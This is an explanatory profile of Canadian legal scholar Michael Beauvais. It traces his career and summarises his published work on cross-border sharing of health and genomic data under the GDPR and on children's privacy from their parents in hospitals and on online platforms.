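# Michael Beauvais: from genomics policy at McGill to the Schwartz Reisman Institute

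## Education, posts and current role

Michael J. S. Beauvais is a Canadian legal scholar who works on privacy and data protection, mostly concerning health data or young people. Around 2020 he worked at McGill University's Centre of Genomics and Policy in Montreal, and then began a doctorate in law at the University of Toronto. By July 2026 he was a Max Weber Fellow in the law department of the European University Institute in Florence, according to the *Affiliated Fellows* page of NYU School of Law, with which he is also affiliated. Most of his published papers are about sharing health and genomic data for research, and his dissertation is about children's privacy from their parents. In November 2023 he appeared before a parliamentary committee in Ottawa that was studying Bill C-27, a federal bill on privacy and AI.

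### Personal data and the law that governs it

Personal data, which Canadian statutes call "personal information", is information about an identified or identifiable person. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a person is identifiable. A hospital that replaces the names on its patient records with codes still holds personal data if someone could identify the patients by using the key to the codes or matching the records against a second dataset. Genomic data is hard to make anonymous because a long enough stretch of DNA sequence belongs to only one person, identical twins aside. It also reveals something about that person's parents, siblings and children.

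Data protection law governs when and how organisations may collect, use, keep and disclose personal data. It only partly overlaps with privacy in the everyday sense. It covers plenty of information that nobody would call secret, such as a work email address, and it mostly does not regulate what members of a household do to one another.

The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a task in the public interest, to use personal data, and using health or genetic data requires a further justification. People can demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, have mistakes corrected and in some cases have the data erased. The regulation can also bind a foreign organisation that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors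 their behaviour there, and it restricts sending personal data to other countries. An adequacy decision, an EU finding that another country protects personal data well enough, lets data flow to that country without further safeguards.

That reach is why a research centre in Montreal needed people who knew European law. In her opening message to the Centre of Genomics and Policy's *Annual Report 2022* (2022), Bartha Maria Knoppers, then its director, complained that research consortia felt the effects of "cautious, conservative" readings of the GDPR even outside Europe, and that a "privacy chill" in Canada had slowed the transfer of health data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Knoppers had spent her career trying to get such data shared, so this is the account of one side, the side on which Beauvais began.

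### Degrees

Before studying law, Beauvais earned a BA in Urban Systems from McGill and an MSc in International Planning from University College London, according to his University of Toronto Faculty of Law profile, *Michael J. S. Beauvais*. His law degrees are a BA in Jurisprudence from St Edmund Hall, Oxford, and a joint Bachelor of Civil Law and Juris Doctor from McGill. He took the Oxford degree with "senior status", which lets graduates finish the undergraduate law course in two years instead of three. The McGill programme teaches both the civil law that Quebec inherited from France and the common law that the other provinces inherited from England, which was useful preparation for his later work comparing Canadian and European rules.

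The Toronto profile gives no dates for his education, but he had all of these degrees by the time of the 2020 annual report, which lists them in his biography (Centre of Genomics and Policy, 2020). That biography places human geography, Italian literature and urban planning in "a former life" and says they still inform how he looks at law and ethics. The Toronto profile also lists a certificate in childhood ethics from VOICE (Views On Interdisciplinary Childhood Ethics), a McGill programme, which the 2020 biography does not mention. He may have earned it later, or the centre may have left it out because it is not a degree.

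### The Centre of Genomics and Policy

The centre's staff study the legal and ethical norms around genetics and health care, rather than genetics itself, and compare them across countries. They also draft the policies, consent documents and governance frameworks that scientific projects need before they can recruit participants or share data.

The centre worked on PRISMES, a Quebec study that ended in 2020. PRISMES looked for the genetic causes of unexplained rare diseases in children and young adults and aimed to build a biobank for later research. The centre's staff prepared the documents for approval by an independent research ethics committee, which studies with human participants require, and continued to advise as the project changed and foreign research groups joined. The centre also hosts the committee that decides which outside researchers may use MSSNG, a very large database of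 genomes from people with autism and their families. That committee approved seven new applications in 2023, according to the Centre of Genomics and Policy's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024).

Academic associates do much of this work, under the centre's professors. In 2020 there were eighteen, many of them lawyers, along with a molecular biologist who had retrained in law, a sociologist and a political scientist. Each had their own area. Emily Kirby, for instance, wrote ethical and legal documents for data-sharing projects, and Michael Lang studied health apps, artificial intelligence and the duties of doctors. The Centre of Genomics and Policy described Beauvais's area as the governance of genomic, neurological and other health data in Canada and Europe. He was also interested in science policy and its relation to human rights law, and in how different countries regulate biomedical research.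 According to his biography, he also "hopes to explore" the ethical and legal problems of research with children and adolescents, an early sign of the subject he later took to Toronto. AI was already on the centre's list of topics, but it is not in his biography.

The Centre of Genomics and Policy (2019) listed him as a research assistant. A year later he was an academic associate, as were three other assistants from the same list. The Organization for Human Brain Mapping's speaker page from that year, *Michael Beauvais*, describes him as a researcher at the centre and, in his own words, "foremost a jurist". The team list in the centre's 2022 report does not include him, so he left after the 2020 report and no later than 2022.

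The publication list on his Toronto profile fits those dates, with ten of its seventeen peer-reviewed articles appearing in 2020 and 2021. He co-wrote all seventeen, which is normal in biomedical policy but makes it hard to tell which ideas are his. He also wrote for newspapers in these years, in French and English. In 2020 he and Knoppers published a piece in *Le Devoir* asking who was afraid of data sharing. In 2021 he argued in *The Globe and Mail* that Canada's tax return system put the privacy of millions of people at risk. The profile names no co-author for that article.

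### Bartha Maria Knoppers and the 2025 volume

Knoppers is the most frequent co-author on that list. She earned her doctorate at the Sorbonne in 1985 with a thesis on the ethical and legal implications of new reproductive technologies, and spent much of the next four decades helping to write international rules for genetics. The Centre of Genomics and Policy credits her with helping to draft UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights of 1997 and the OECD's 2017 recommendation on the governance of health data. She also worked on the responsible data sharing framework of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that sets standards for exchanging genomic data. From 2001 she held the Canada Research Chair in Law and Medicine, a federally funded professorship. She founded the centre in 2009, when she moved to McGill from the Université de Montréal.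 She handed over the directorship in May 2023 and gave up the chair in spring 2024.

Her legal argument for sharing data starts from a human right that gets little attention, everyone's right under Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. If that right means anything in practice, a rule that prevents useful health data from being shared limits a human right even if it also brings a benefit, and a regulator has to weigh the two. The argument has outlasted her directorship. The Centre of Genomics and Policy's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), published after her long-standing colleague Yann Joly took over, bases the centre's research programme on the rights to science, non-discrimination and health.

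When Knoppers retired, Beauvais co-edited a book of essays for her with Edward Dove, a professor of law at Maynooth University in Ireland, and Vasiliki Rahimzadeh of Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, who had been a doctoral student at the centre when Beauvais was a research assistant there. *Promoting the “Human” in Law, Policy, and Medicine* was published by Brill in 2025 and is free to read. It has 57 contributors and sixteen chapters, with short personal tributes between them. The chapters cover the range of Knoppers's own work, from population biobanks and newborn screening to genetic testing and health insurance. Two of them directly concern Beauvais's fields. In one, Adrian Thorogood and Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor, who have both written papers with him, review Knoppers's work on data sharing. In the other, the Belgian bioethicist Pascal Borry discusses what a child's "best interests"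 means in paediatric ethics.

Beauvais co-wrote the introduction with the other two editors but contributed no chapter of his own, so the book is better evidence of his background than of his views. It is also deliberately affectionate toward Knoppers. In the preface, the three editors count themselves "among the luckiest" to have learned from her, and the book does not include the case against her approach to data sharing.

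### Toronto, the Schwartz Reisman Institute and New York

Beauvais went to Toronto for the SJD, or Doctor of Juridical Science, the law faculty's research doctorate. His thesis, *Transparent Youth*, examines the legal duties of online platforms to protect young people's privacy from their parents. Sara Grimes, who holds a chair in scientific and technological literacy at McGill, sits on his thesis committee. He paid for the work partly with a Canada Graduate Scholarship from the federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law gives no starting date, but he was a doctoral candidate there by 2023, when he won additional funding.

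This was a one-year graduate fellowship at the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a University of Toronto institute that studies how new technologies, particularly AI, affect society and how to govern them. Its fellowships fund interdisciplinary research, and fellows take part in the institute's events and public outreach. The Schwartz Reisman Institute (2023) chose sixteen graduate fellows for 2023–24, and Beauvais was the only one from the Faculty of Law. Some of the others worked directly on AI. Silviu Pitis, a computer scientist, studied what objective a general-purpose artificial agent should pursue, and Michael Zhang, also in computer science, looked for ways to build safety features into neural networks through training. Others worked on subjects far from AI, including Wenxi Liao, who studied green roofs.

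Beauvais's entry describes a project on information technology, data protection law and privacy between adolescents and their parents. The project aims to develop legal frameworks that support young people's digital privacy. The entry does not mention AI, although the institute's stated purpose for its fellowships includes "the use of AI for social good". The fellowship shows that an institute with a strong interest in AI chose to support a project on children's data, but it does not show that the project is about AI.

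He seems to have kept his connection to the institute after the year ended. His biography in Dove and colleagues' volume, which has a preface dated September 2024, lists him as an affiliate, while an undated profile, the Childhood, Law & Policy Network's *Mr Michael J. S. Beauvais*, lists him as a fellow. "Affiliate" is the safer word for the later period, since he is not among the fifteen graduate fellows whom the Schwartz Reisman Institute (2025) announced for 2025–26.

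Both biographies also list a second affiliation, with the Information Law Institute, a research centre at New York University's law school. He signed the preface to the Knoppers volume from New York, so by then he was apparently living or working there at least part of the time. The network's profile first lists the disciplines he draws on, which are law, privacy studies, media studies and childhood studies, and then adds that he "has also published on" biomedical research. The 2020 biography used the opposite order.

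### Position in late 2026

Beauvais's most recent post on record is a Max Weber Fellowship at the European University Institute, a graduate and research university in Florence. The fellowships are for postdoctoral researchers, so he has probably completed the SJD, although the Toronto profile, which is older, lists him as a candidate. He was in the post by July 2026, when NYU School of Law listed him as both a Max Weber Fellow and one of its own affiliated fellows.

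His subject has also shifted slightly. At Toronto he asked what platforms owe young users whose parents want to see what they do there. In Florence he is studying how the law regulates young people's access to digital media and the Internet, which involves tort law and health law as well as data protection.

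## Sharing health and genomic data across borders

Suppose a hospital in Montreal leads a study of a rare muscle disease, with partner hospitals in Dublin and Helsinki. No single country has enough patients, so the team wants to pool genomes from all three and recruit more patients elsewhere in the EU through a phone app. An ethics committee must approve the study at each site, and usually in every other country where the app recruits anyone. The Irish and Finnish hospitals must also comply with the GDPR, and with the rules their countries have added to it, both to use the patients' data and to send it to Montreal. Most of what Beauvais published while at McGill deals with part of this problem.

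### Accepting another country's ethics review

Beauvais's own contribution is clearest in *International Coordination of Research Ethics Review* (Thorogood and Beauvais, 2021), because the two authors state that they contributed equally to all of it. *International Coordination of Research Ethics Review* looks at genomics studies that recruit people online, take their consent through an app and post them a sample kit. Such a study can reach patients anywhere, but without a local partner it may be unable to get a local ethics review. The requirement for local review, which is meant to protect participants, can then in effect ban the study.

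The solution they examine came from Mark Rothstein of the University of Louisville and colleagues, who suggested it in 2019 after surveying the law in 31 countries, a project on which Beauvais was a research assistant. The idea is to copy the EU's adequacy decisions, in which the European Commission looks at a country's legal system as a whole and judges whether its protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Argentina passed, so a company there can receive European data and simply follow Argentine law. If Finland took the same approach to ethics review and recognised Canada, the Montreal team could recruit Finns through its app with only its own committee's approval.

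Thorogood and Beauvais describe how Finland would assess a foreign system. Finland's national bioethics committee, or a similar body, would first list the aims of the country's own rules. These might include informed and freely given consent, the age at which minors can consent, a reasonable balance of risk and benefit, and committees with a proper mandate and membership. The list has to be fairly short because each added detail makes a foreign system less likely to pass.

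The Finnish body would then ask whether Canada's rules do the same job, even if they are worded differently. Comparing the written rules should be easy, because most countries' rules draw on the same international documents, such as the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki. Finding out whether Canadian committees do their job well is harder. Thorogood and Beauvais suggest audits, certification and reading a sample of their decisions.

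Finally, Finland would issue its decision, with exceptions or extra conditions if it wanted them. The main example of an exception is research with Indigenous peoples. Canada's national research ethics policy has a chapter on it, and such rules come from long engagement with particular communities, which a committee in Helsinki could not replace. Extra conditions have a precedent in data protection, where the EU recognised Japan only after requiring Japanese companies to take additional measures for some sensitive data.

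The borrowed model is in one way safer for ethics review than for data protection, where few checks happen before an organisation starts using data. The Montreal committee would still have reviewed the study. But there are no agreed criteria for judging whether an ethics committee protects people, and no central body collects the relevant data, so Finland might end up comparing only paperwork.

The incentives are a bigger problem. European companies benefit when the EU recognises another country, because they can then send data there. Finland would be doing the work mostly for Canadian researchers, who would also have less reason to take on Finnish partners. Thorogood and Beauvais admit this, and rely on altruism and reciprocal deals between similar countries. They also admit that a few decisions would achieve little. If Peru recognised twenty countries, researchers from those countries could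 recruit more easily only in Peru. By 2021 the EU had recognised only 14 jurisdictions.

The proposal reached a wider audience in February 2022, when Rothstein, Zawati and colleagues published *Streamlining ethics review for international health research* in *Science*. Beauvais is fourth of fifteen authors. The paper applies the proposal to international health research generally, which would include the Dublin and Helsinki hospitals as well as the app. It focuses less on how to compare legal systems and more on administration. For example, each country's regulator would publish a list of the countries whose reviews it accepts. A country could still require local approval for clinical research, a local collaborator or insurance for participants. If many did, a hospital-based study like this one might gain very little.

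The article also reports that most of the legal experts in the 31-country survey said their country had no official ruling on how its ethics rules applied to research led from abroad. Experts from only five countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain) said that approval in the researcher's country was enough, possibly with exceptions for clinical trials. The Helsinki team could therefore probably recruit Canadians online with only its own committee's approval, but the Montreal team could not count on the same treatment in Finland.

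The evidence that a single review works comes from within countries, including the United Kingdom and Canada, where Rothstein and colleagues say it has been more efficient and consistent. That is encouraging, but committees in one country usually share a legal framework. Rothstein and colleagues also note that committees in the same country often disagree about the same study, which is a good argument against requiring five reviews but also a reason to be nervous about relying on one. They suggest sending the same protocol to committees in several countries and comparing the results, which would help show whether one review is enough. They would start with rich countries, because poorer ones could lose research partnerships and the chance to develop their own committees.

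Rahimzadeh, Ambe and de Vries (2023) report in *Enhancing Reciprocity, Equity and Quality of Ethics Review for Multisite Research* that faster procedures during the Ebola and H1N1 outbreaks had wide support but also drew criticism for poor coordination between committees. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) reports that many countries also consider a study's long-term implications for society. These countries may not accept a review that looked only at the risks to participants. *A roadmap for fostering timely regulatory and ethics approvals* (2025), an article on clinical trials, still lists fragmented reviews among the key issues from the pandemic.

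### Legal grounds for using the data

Even with every ethics approval, the Dublin and Helsinki hospitals need what Becker, Thorogood and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Research*, call a "triple authorization" under the GDPR. They need the usual legal ground, an extra justification for health and genetic data, and a third ground for sending the data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Regina Becker of the University of Luxembourg is the first of the paper's four authors, and Beauvais is the last. They wrote it in the first months of the pandemic as a guide for research institutions.

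The hospitals will be asking patients for consent anyway, but it may not serve as the legal basis for sharing their data, because European regulators are stricter about consent than ethics committees are. Consent has to be freely given, which is doubtful when a very ill patient is answering their own doctor. It also has to be specific, which is difficult when researchers will reuse the data for questions nobody has thought of yet. And patients can withdraw it at any time, after which the hospital generally has to stop using their data and erase it. Becker and colleagues point out that this seems to contradict another part of the GDPR, which limits the right to erasure where it would seriously impair research.

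They prefer to rely on a task in the public interest. The hospitals would still ask patients to take part, because research ethics requires it, but the legality of using the data would no longer depend on their answer. But EU or national law has to establish the public interest task, and countries have done this very unevenly. Finnish law lets researchers use this basis for scientific purposes and sets technical safeguards. Ireland made explicit consent a condition of health research, with narrow exceptions. The two hospitals would collect the same data for the same study on different terms, and the team in Montreal might have to keep track of which patients' data it must delete if they change their minds.

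Old hospital records are even harder to share. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data, but lawyers disagree about whether a second organisation can rely on that presumption. Edward Dove, who later edited the Knoppers volume with Beauvais, had questioned whether it can, and a Swedish government inquiry concluded that the second organisation needs its own legal ground. Becker and colleagues consider the presumption a precarious basis for collaborative research.

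Becker and colleagues want European countries to write clearer and more uniform public interest rules, including emergency ones for pandemics. One objection is that patients would lose a veto over how researchers use their data. They respond with safeguards such as encryption, coding and collecting less data, but note that the GDPR does not specify which safeguards are enough. Beauvais also wrote about pandemic data sharing for general readers in his 2020 *Le Devoir* article with Knoppers, and wrote another opinion piece about a pandemic treaty.

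### Sending the data to Montreal

An adequacy decision is the simplest way to send data abroad. Canada has one, but it covers only organisations subject to the country's federal private-sector privacy act. That act generally does not apply to public hospitals, so the Montreal team needs another way to transfer data.

The usual safeguard is a set of standard contractual clauses, published by the European Commission, in which the recipient promises to follow rules close to the GDPR's. Before using them, the Dublin hospital has to check that Canadian law would let the Montreal hospital keep its promises. This requirement comes from the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2015 and 2020 that the Commission had wrongly found US data protection adequate, given American surveillance and the lack of legal remedies for Europeans. A hospital's data protection officer now has to make the same kind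 of assessment of another country's surveillance law.

In *Bridging the European Data Sharing Divide in Genomic Science* (2022), Molnár-Gábor, Beauvais and colleagues argue that this is far too much to ask of researchers. Beauvais is the second of six authors, after Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor, a law professor at Heidelberg. American partners are even harder to work with than Canadian ones, because many American public institutions cannot legally sign the clauses. As a result, European researchers often cannot send genetic data, even with patients' names removed, to a widely used University of Michigan server that fills in missing parts of genetic datasets.

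The other routes are narrower. Binding corporate rules let a multinational company move data between its own branches, but the three hospitals are separate organisations. The GDPR also allows exceptions based on explicit consent to a particular transfer or on important reasons of public interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted the fight against COVID-19 as such a reason, but it does not want exceptions to become routine.

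Anonymising the data would take it outside the GDPR. But the board says anonymisation must be irreversible, and for genomes that would mean removing much of what makes them useful. The team could no longer follow patients over time or tell them about a finding that mattered to their treatment. Anonymisation also tends to remove more data about small population groups, because their rarer characteristics make them easier to identify.

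### Proposed remedies

Molnár-Gábor and colleagues argue that health research should not have to wait for governments to agree about surveillance. Among other things, they propose that the Commission assess a country's health research sector separately. The GDPR already allows adequacy decisions for a single sector, and Canadian researchers have strong confidentiality duties that do not appear in the privacy statutes. For instance, the ethics rules for federally funded research may require them to contest a court order for participants' data.

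I don't think this solves the problem where surveillance is the main concern, for reasons the paper itself gives. A researcher's duty of confidentiality does not bind an intelligence agency, and the paper acknowledges that a sector cannot be adequate if surveillance law overrides its protections. The paper also discusses extra contract terms, such as a duty to fight disclosure orders in court or to compensate patients regardless of fault. These might work reasonably well against ordinary police requests, but they would do little about secret surveillance.

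A more promising idea is to leave the data in Europe. Researchers in Montreal would log in to a secure European server, run their analysis there and take away only the results. Molnár-Gábor and colleagues argue that this should not count as an international transfer. They cite a 2003 Court of Justice judgment that putting personal data on a web page does not automatically transfer it to every country where someone could read it. The European Data Protection Board takes a broader view, under which making data available to someone abroad can be a transfer. Either way, there would be no copy in Montreal to seize, although a court might still try to order a researcher to log in.

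The EU was already planning something similar, the European Health Data Space. Under the 2022 draft, hospitals and research institutions would have to make health data, including genomic data, available through national bodies, and researchers would work on it in secure environments without downloading it. Molnár-Gábor and colleagues welcomed the idea but thought the draft repeated many of the GDPR's problems. Foreign systems would have to pass something like an adequacy assessment before connecting, even though no data would leave the secure environment. European bodies could also be liable for their foreign partners' mistakes, which would make them reluctant to accept any.

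### Changes since 2025

The European Health Data Space became law in March 2025, but most of its rules on research access apply only from 2029, and those for genomic data from 2031. Countries outside the EU cannot connect their own systems until the mid-2030s. The regulation does very little for the Montreal study today. Royo, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic data sharing in research across Europe*, still describe it as an upcoming opportunity.

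In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. In November the Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR. Such a test could make it easier to share coded questionnaires or laboratory results, but would probably help less with whole genomes, which researchers can match against other genetic databases.

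Canada's Bill C-27 would have replaced the private-sector act on which the EU's adequacy decision depends, but it lapsed in January 2025.

### A code of conduct for genomics

Researchers could also agree on common rules themselves. In 2022 Amal Matar and nine co-authors, with Beauvais listed last, proposed an international code of conduct for sharing genomic data, having put a draft to a panel of experts in September 2020. According to Segerdahl's (2022) summary on Uppsala University's research ethics blog, the code has ten ethical principles and 23 articles of best practice. The articles cover the collection, storage and sharing of data, public engagement, the treatment of data from low- and middle-income countries, and what to do when an authority compels disclosure.

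For the Montreal study, a code like this could settle many practical questions in advance, but it would not by itself give the Dublin hospital a legal ground for sending data to Canada. The GDPR allows codes of conduct to provide that ground, and European regulators adopted guidelines on using them this way in February 2022, as the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *The need for research on GDPR codes of conduct* explains. Such a code needs official approval, and the recipient must make binding commitments to follow it.

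Molnár-Gábor and Korbel (2020) warned in *Genomic data sharing in Europe is stumbling* that codes were "no panacea", although they expected immediate benefits from them. One reason for caution, given in the later paper with Beauvais, is that a code cannot stop a foreign government from demanding the data.

### Open data at the Canadian Open Neuroscience Platform

The Canadian Open Neuroscience Platform, which takes a different approach, is a working online portal for sharing brain research data and software. Some of its data is open to anyone. Bernier, Knoppers and colleagues (2024) describe its rules in *Open Data Governance at the Canadian Open Neuroscience Platform (CONP)*. Alexander Bernier, also of the McGill centre, is the first author and Beauvais is the fourth.

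Beauvais had a larger part in some of the earlier work. He was second author, after Knoppers, on the platform's 2022 ethics toolkit, and first author on a 2021 *NeuroImage* article with Knoppers and Judy Illes about neuroimaging, open science and ethics. He is also one of fifteen authors on *The Canadian Open Neuroscience Platform* (Harding, Bermudez and colleagues, 2023) and one of several dozen on *Data and Tools Integration in the Canadian Open Neuroscience Platform* (Poline, Das and colleagues, 2023). Those two papers show that he was involved in the project, but not what he contributed.

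Many health databases use controlled access, in which a committee checks each researcher's request. This protects participants after they hand over their data, but it is slow, expensive, and especially hard on researchers in poorer countries or outside universities. The platform instead does most of its checking before anyone uploads data to its own server. After that, the data is open and nobody reviews how people use it.

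Suppose the Montreal hospital also has brain scans to share. It must first remove names, birth dates and facial features so that the risk of identifying a patient is low. The consent forms must cover worldwide open sharing and commercial use, and must state that some risk of identification remains and that patients cannot withdraw data already shared. When it uploads the scans, the hospital confirms that it has consent or another valid authorisation, chooses a licence, and gives the ethics approval number if an ethics committee oversaw the study.

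The Dublin hospital would have trouble doing the same. Scans with a low but real risk of identification may still be personal data under the GDPR, and if the hospital relies on consent, patients must be able to withdraw it. Bernier and colleagues say that other countries can adapt the platform's approach, but these two conditions look hard to reconcile with European law. The portal allows the hospital to keep its scans in a separate repository with controlled access and list them on the portal instead, where researchers could find them and apply for access under the repository's rules.

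The main objection to the open model is that no one can take data back once it is public, and methods of identifying people keep improving. Open data can also harm a group even when no individual is identifiable, for example if someone uses it to support a damaging claim about a community. The platform relies largely on ethics committees and community organisations to spot that risk before upload. Bernier and colleagues give no figures on misuse or re-identification, so it is hard to judge how well this works. They also left some of the hardest cases for later, including how to adapt the rules for Indigenous communities and for people who cannot consent for themselves, such as young children and some patients with neurodegenerative diseases.

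## Children's privacy from their parents

Parents usually make decisions for their children, and they need information to do so. As a child grows up, she may have good reasons to keep some of that information to herself. A hospital or company that holds it has to choose between telling the parents and protecting the child's privacy. Beauvais first wrote about this choice in hospitals, then turned to online platforms in his doctorate.

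### Parents' access to raw genomic data

In *Parental Access to Children's Raw Genomic Data in Canada*, Beauvais, Thorogood and colleagues (2021) ask when parents can get the files from their child's genome sequencing. Beauvais is the first of six authors and did the legal research, most of it on Ontario.

Raw genomic data is the output of a sequencing machine and its software before anyone has interpreted it. Some files contain the short stretches of DNA that the machine read, and others show where the child's DNA differs from a reference genome. A doctor's report might answer one question, such as why a child has seizures. The raw data covers the whole genome, so someone with the right software could also check it for the risk of diseases that appear only in middle age.

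Parents may want the data for a second medical opinion, to plan another pregnancy or to give to researchers studying the child's disease. They could also send it to a consumer service that interprets genomes (one study counted 35) or put it in a public database. The child might then learn about an untreatable condition she would rather not have known about, or face discrimination from an insurer. Ethicists often discuss this using the philosopher Joel Feinberg's "right to an open future", the idea that parents should leave some decisions for the child to make as an adult.

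Under Ontario's health privacy law, patients have a right to the data a hospital holds about them, and parents generally exercise it for children under 16. The right includes raw data. The province's privacy commissioner has rejected the argument that raw data is not information, reasoning that hospitals would then have no duty under that law to keep it secure. A patient can generally get any data her doctor could reasonably use, but the hospital does not have to develop new methods to extract it.

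A parent must use this right on the child's behalf and in the child's best interests. The commissioner once turned down a father who acted in good faith but wanted his son's records for his own purposes. But hospitals seldom know why a parent is asking, and Beauvais and colleagues found very few such cases in any of the four provinces they studied. The rules on capacity, meaning a child's legal ability to decide without a parent, usually protect an older child better.

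### A request for a 15-year-old's file

Suppose a father in Toronto asks a hospital for his 15-year-old daughter's raw genomic data, and she does not want him to have it. If she consented to the test herself as part of her medical care, he has no right to the data unless she agrees. Many 15-year-olds can consent to their own treatment, because Ontario law presumes that patients of any age can do so unless they cannot understand the relevant information or appreciate the likely consequences.

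If a parent consented to a child's test when she was six, her current capacity determines whether she can now decide for herself. She has legal capacity if she can understand the information relevant to the decision and appreciate its reasonably foreseeable consequences. If she has capacity, her decision overrides her parent's, even though she had no say in the original test.

In practice, she may never get the chance to object. An administrator who has never met her will probably handle the request, and the law does not explicitly require anyone to check her capacity first. Unless the hospital knows that she disagrees, it will probably send her father the data. Beauvais and colleagues suggest that the hospital's general duty to act reasonably may require it to consider her capacity.

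The answer changes if the test was mainly for research. Her agreement to join a hospital study would not alone block her father's request, so she would have to show that she has the capacity to decide about the data. If the researchers used the data solely for research, neither she nor her father would have a right to it. A university project would fall under a different Ontario law, which exempts all records associated with research. The researchers could still choose to share the data.

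Where she lives also matters. In Quebec, the hospital would have to ask her and follow her answer, because she is at least 14. In British Columbia, hospitals tend to require the child's authorisation from about the age of 12. In Alberta, her father would have to prove that she does not understand her right of access and the consequences of using it, which would be difficult with most 15-year-olds. Quebec's rule looks best for this girl because it does not depend on an administrator thinking to ask about her, though it would do less for a mature 13-year-old.

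Beauvais and colleagues advise staff to talk to the father before sending anything. He may only want to know whether his daughter has a treatable disease, and an existing report may already answer that. Staff should also consult the daughter in a way that suits her age, and explain the privacy risks of sharing a genome. They should refuse him on best-interests grounds only when he is clearly acting for some other purpose. Research projects should set their policy before recruiting anyone, and perhaps defer more to parents of seriously ill children, who may need the data to manage their care.

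Beauvais and colleagues think the vast majority of parents act in their child's interests, and they warn hospitals against second-guessing them too quickly. That seems right for most families, but a child whose parent is the exception then depends heavily on staff noticing.

### Children in health research

*Coming Out to Play* (Beauvais and Knoppers, 2021), an article about research during the COVID-19 pandemic, presents the threat to children's privacy as coming mostly from researchers, and parents mainly as helpers. Beauvais did the research and drafting. Apart from rules on consent to online services, the GDPR contains little specifically about children. Beauvais and Knoppers try to fill the gap with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes the child's best interests a primary consideration and gives children a right to be heard.

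They doubt that the "mature minor" doctrine, which lets a sufficiently mature child consent to medical treatment, would work well for data. Doctors expect treatment to benefit the patient, and it affects the child's own body. Neither is usually true of adding her records to a research database. They suggest instead that researchers keep explaining a long study to children as the children grow up. When researchers write a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data, they could also consult children and give them a version they can understand.

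The GDPR lets researchers keep research data indefinitely if they have suitable safeguards. They have a good reason to keep children's data, since nobody can go back and measure a twelve-year-old's health at six. Beauvais and Knoppers propose that researchers contact participants when they reach adulthood and let them opt out. This would give participants some control over a decision their parents made for them, although researchers may struggle to find the participants or to recall data they have already shared.

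They are less clear about what happens when a child's interests conflict with science. They quote a UN committee's statement that the child's best interests "shall always prevail" over scientific advancement. But they also say that best interests are only *a* primary consideration, and that researchers could justify keeping data if another interest supersedes the child's. They do not explain how to reconcile these positions.

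Keeping children out of research can also harm them. In *Whither Health Research*, Patrinos, McDougall, Beauvais and Knoppers (2023) argue that a lack of research has left many childhood diseases with few or no ways to treat or prevent them. They want the Convention's right to health to oblige governments, or at least encourage them, to create more opportunities for children to take part in research, while respecting children's other rights. This is close to Knoppers's argument from the right to science, applied to children.

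### *Transparent Youth*

Beauvais's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Youth*, does not appear to be publicly available. On his University of Toronto Faculty of Law profile, he writes that "other intermediaries" as well as platforms have a duty to keep young people's online lives private from their parents. He is also interested in how technology and law shape relationships between people. An author's note to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How will Bill C-27 impact youth privacy?*, which he wrote with Leslie Regan Shade, a professor of information at Toronto, describes the research as combining work on privacy, children's agency, parental authority and communication technologies. These descriptions do not specify what the duty requires, what ages it covers or what exceptions it allows.

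One practical reason to look to platforms is that data protection law mostly does not apply within families, so it does little for a girl whose father reads her messages. But the company that runs her account decides what a parent can see, and legislators can regulate the company.

Suppose the father in Toronto now asks a video game company for his daughter's chat messages. Under the hospital rule, the company would check whether she understands the decision and its consequences, and follow her wishes if she does. Beauvais has been unsure about using capacity this way. In 2021, he and Knoppers thought that extending the mature minor doctrine to data raised "more questions than answers". In *Children's Privacy and Video Games* (2022), Beauvais, Grimes and colleagues cited the genomics paper and suggested a capacity check that would let unusually mature children make more decisions about their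 own data. The process could start with the parents' permission, which would not help a girl who wants to keep something from her father.

He and Shade urge caution because a hospital can ask the doctors and nurses who know the child, while a company rarely knows its young users that well. Companies may also exaggerate children's capacity so that they can claim valid consent for behavioural advertising. Beauvais and Shade still think a competent minor's wishes should prevail over her parents', and they made that point about the Canadian bill.

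### The criticism of parental consent

Privacy law usually relies on parents to protect their children's data. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires online services to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data from a child under 13, and it lets parents have that data deleted. The act does not protect teenagers.

In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, asked whether parental consent was an effective way to protect children's privacy online. Beauvais and colleagues said no, in comments based mainly on research into video games. They argued that consent "offloads too much responsibility onto parents", who cannot reasonably assess what a company does with data. Many games send data to advertising networks through code from other companies, and even the games' developers struggle to understand where it goes. Companies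 may also have to collect sensitive documents to confirm that someone is the child's parent.

They think parents are better placed to decide which games a child plays. For data, they prefer rules that apply whatever a parent agrees to, such as a ban on collecting data from in-game chats. They would also ban personalised advertising on children's platforms, and let people of any age delete data that companies collected before they turned 18.

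One of their proposals does protect children's privacy from their parents. They note that the act does not cover what parents post about their children, and suggest letting children have particularly embarrassing or humiliating posts deleted. They want a balanced rule, because sharing family life online can matter to parents too.

Law professors Danielle Keats Citron of the University of Virginia and Ari Ezra Waldman of the University of California, Irvine, make the broadest attack on parental control in *Rethinking Youth Privacy* (2025). They argue that adults cannot manage their own privacy online, so it makes little sense to expect them to manage their children's as well. The work falls mostly on mothers, and companies keep profiting from the data. They also think that young people need privacy to develop independence and close relationships, and that children who feel watched hide what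 they do. Some parents are dangerous, and children have been beaten or thrown out after adults read their private online activity and discovered that they were gay or transgender.

Citron and Waldman want governments to regulate companies directly and parents to work with their children. They do not want to simply transfer control from parents to children.

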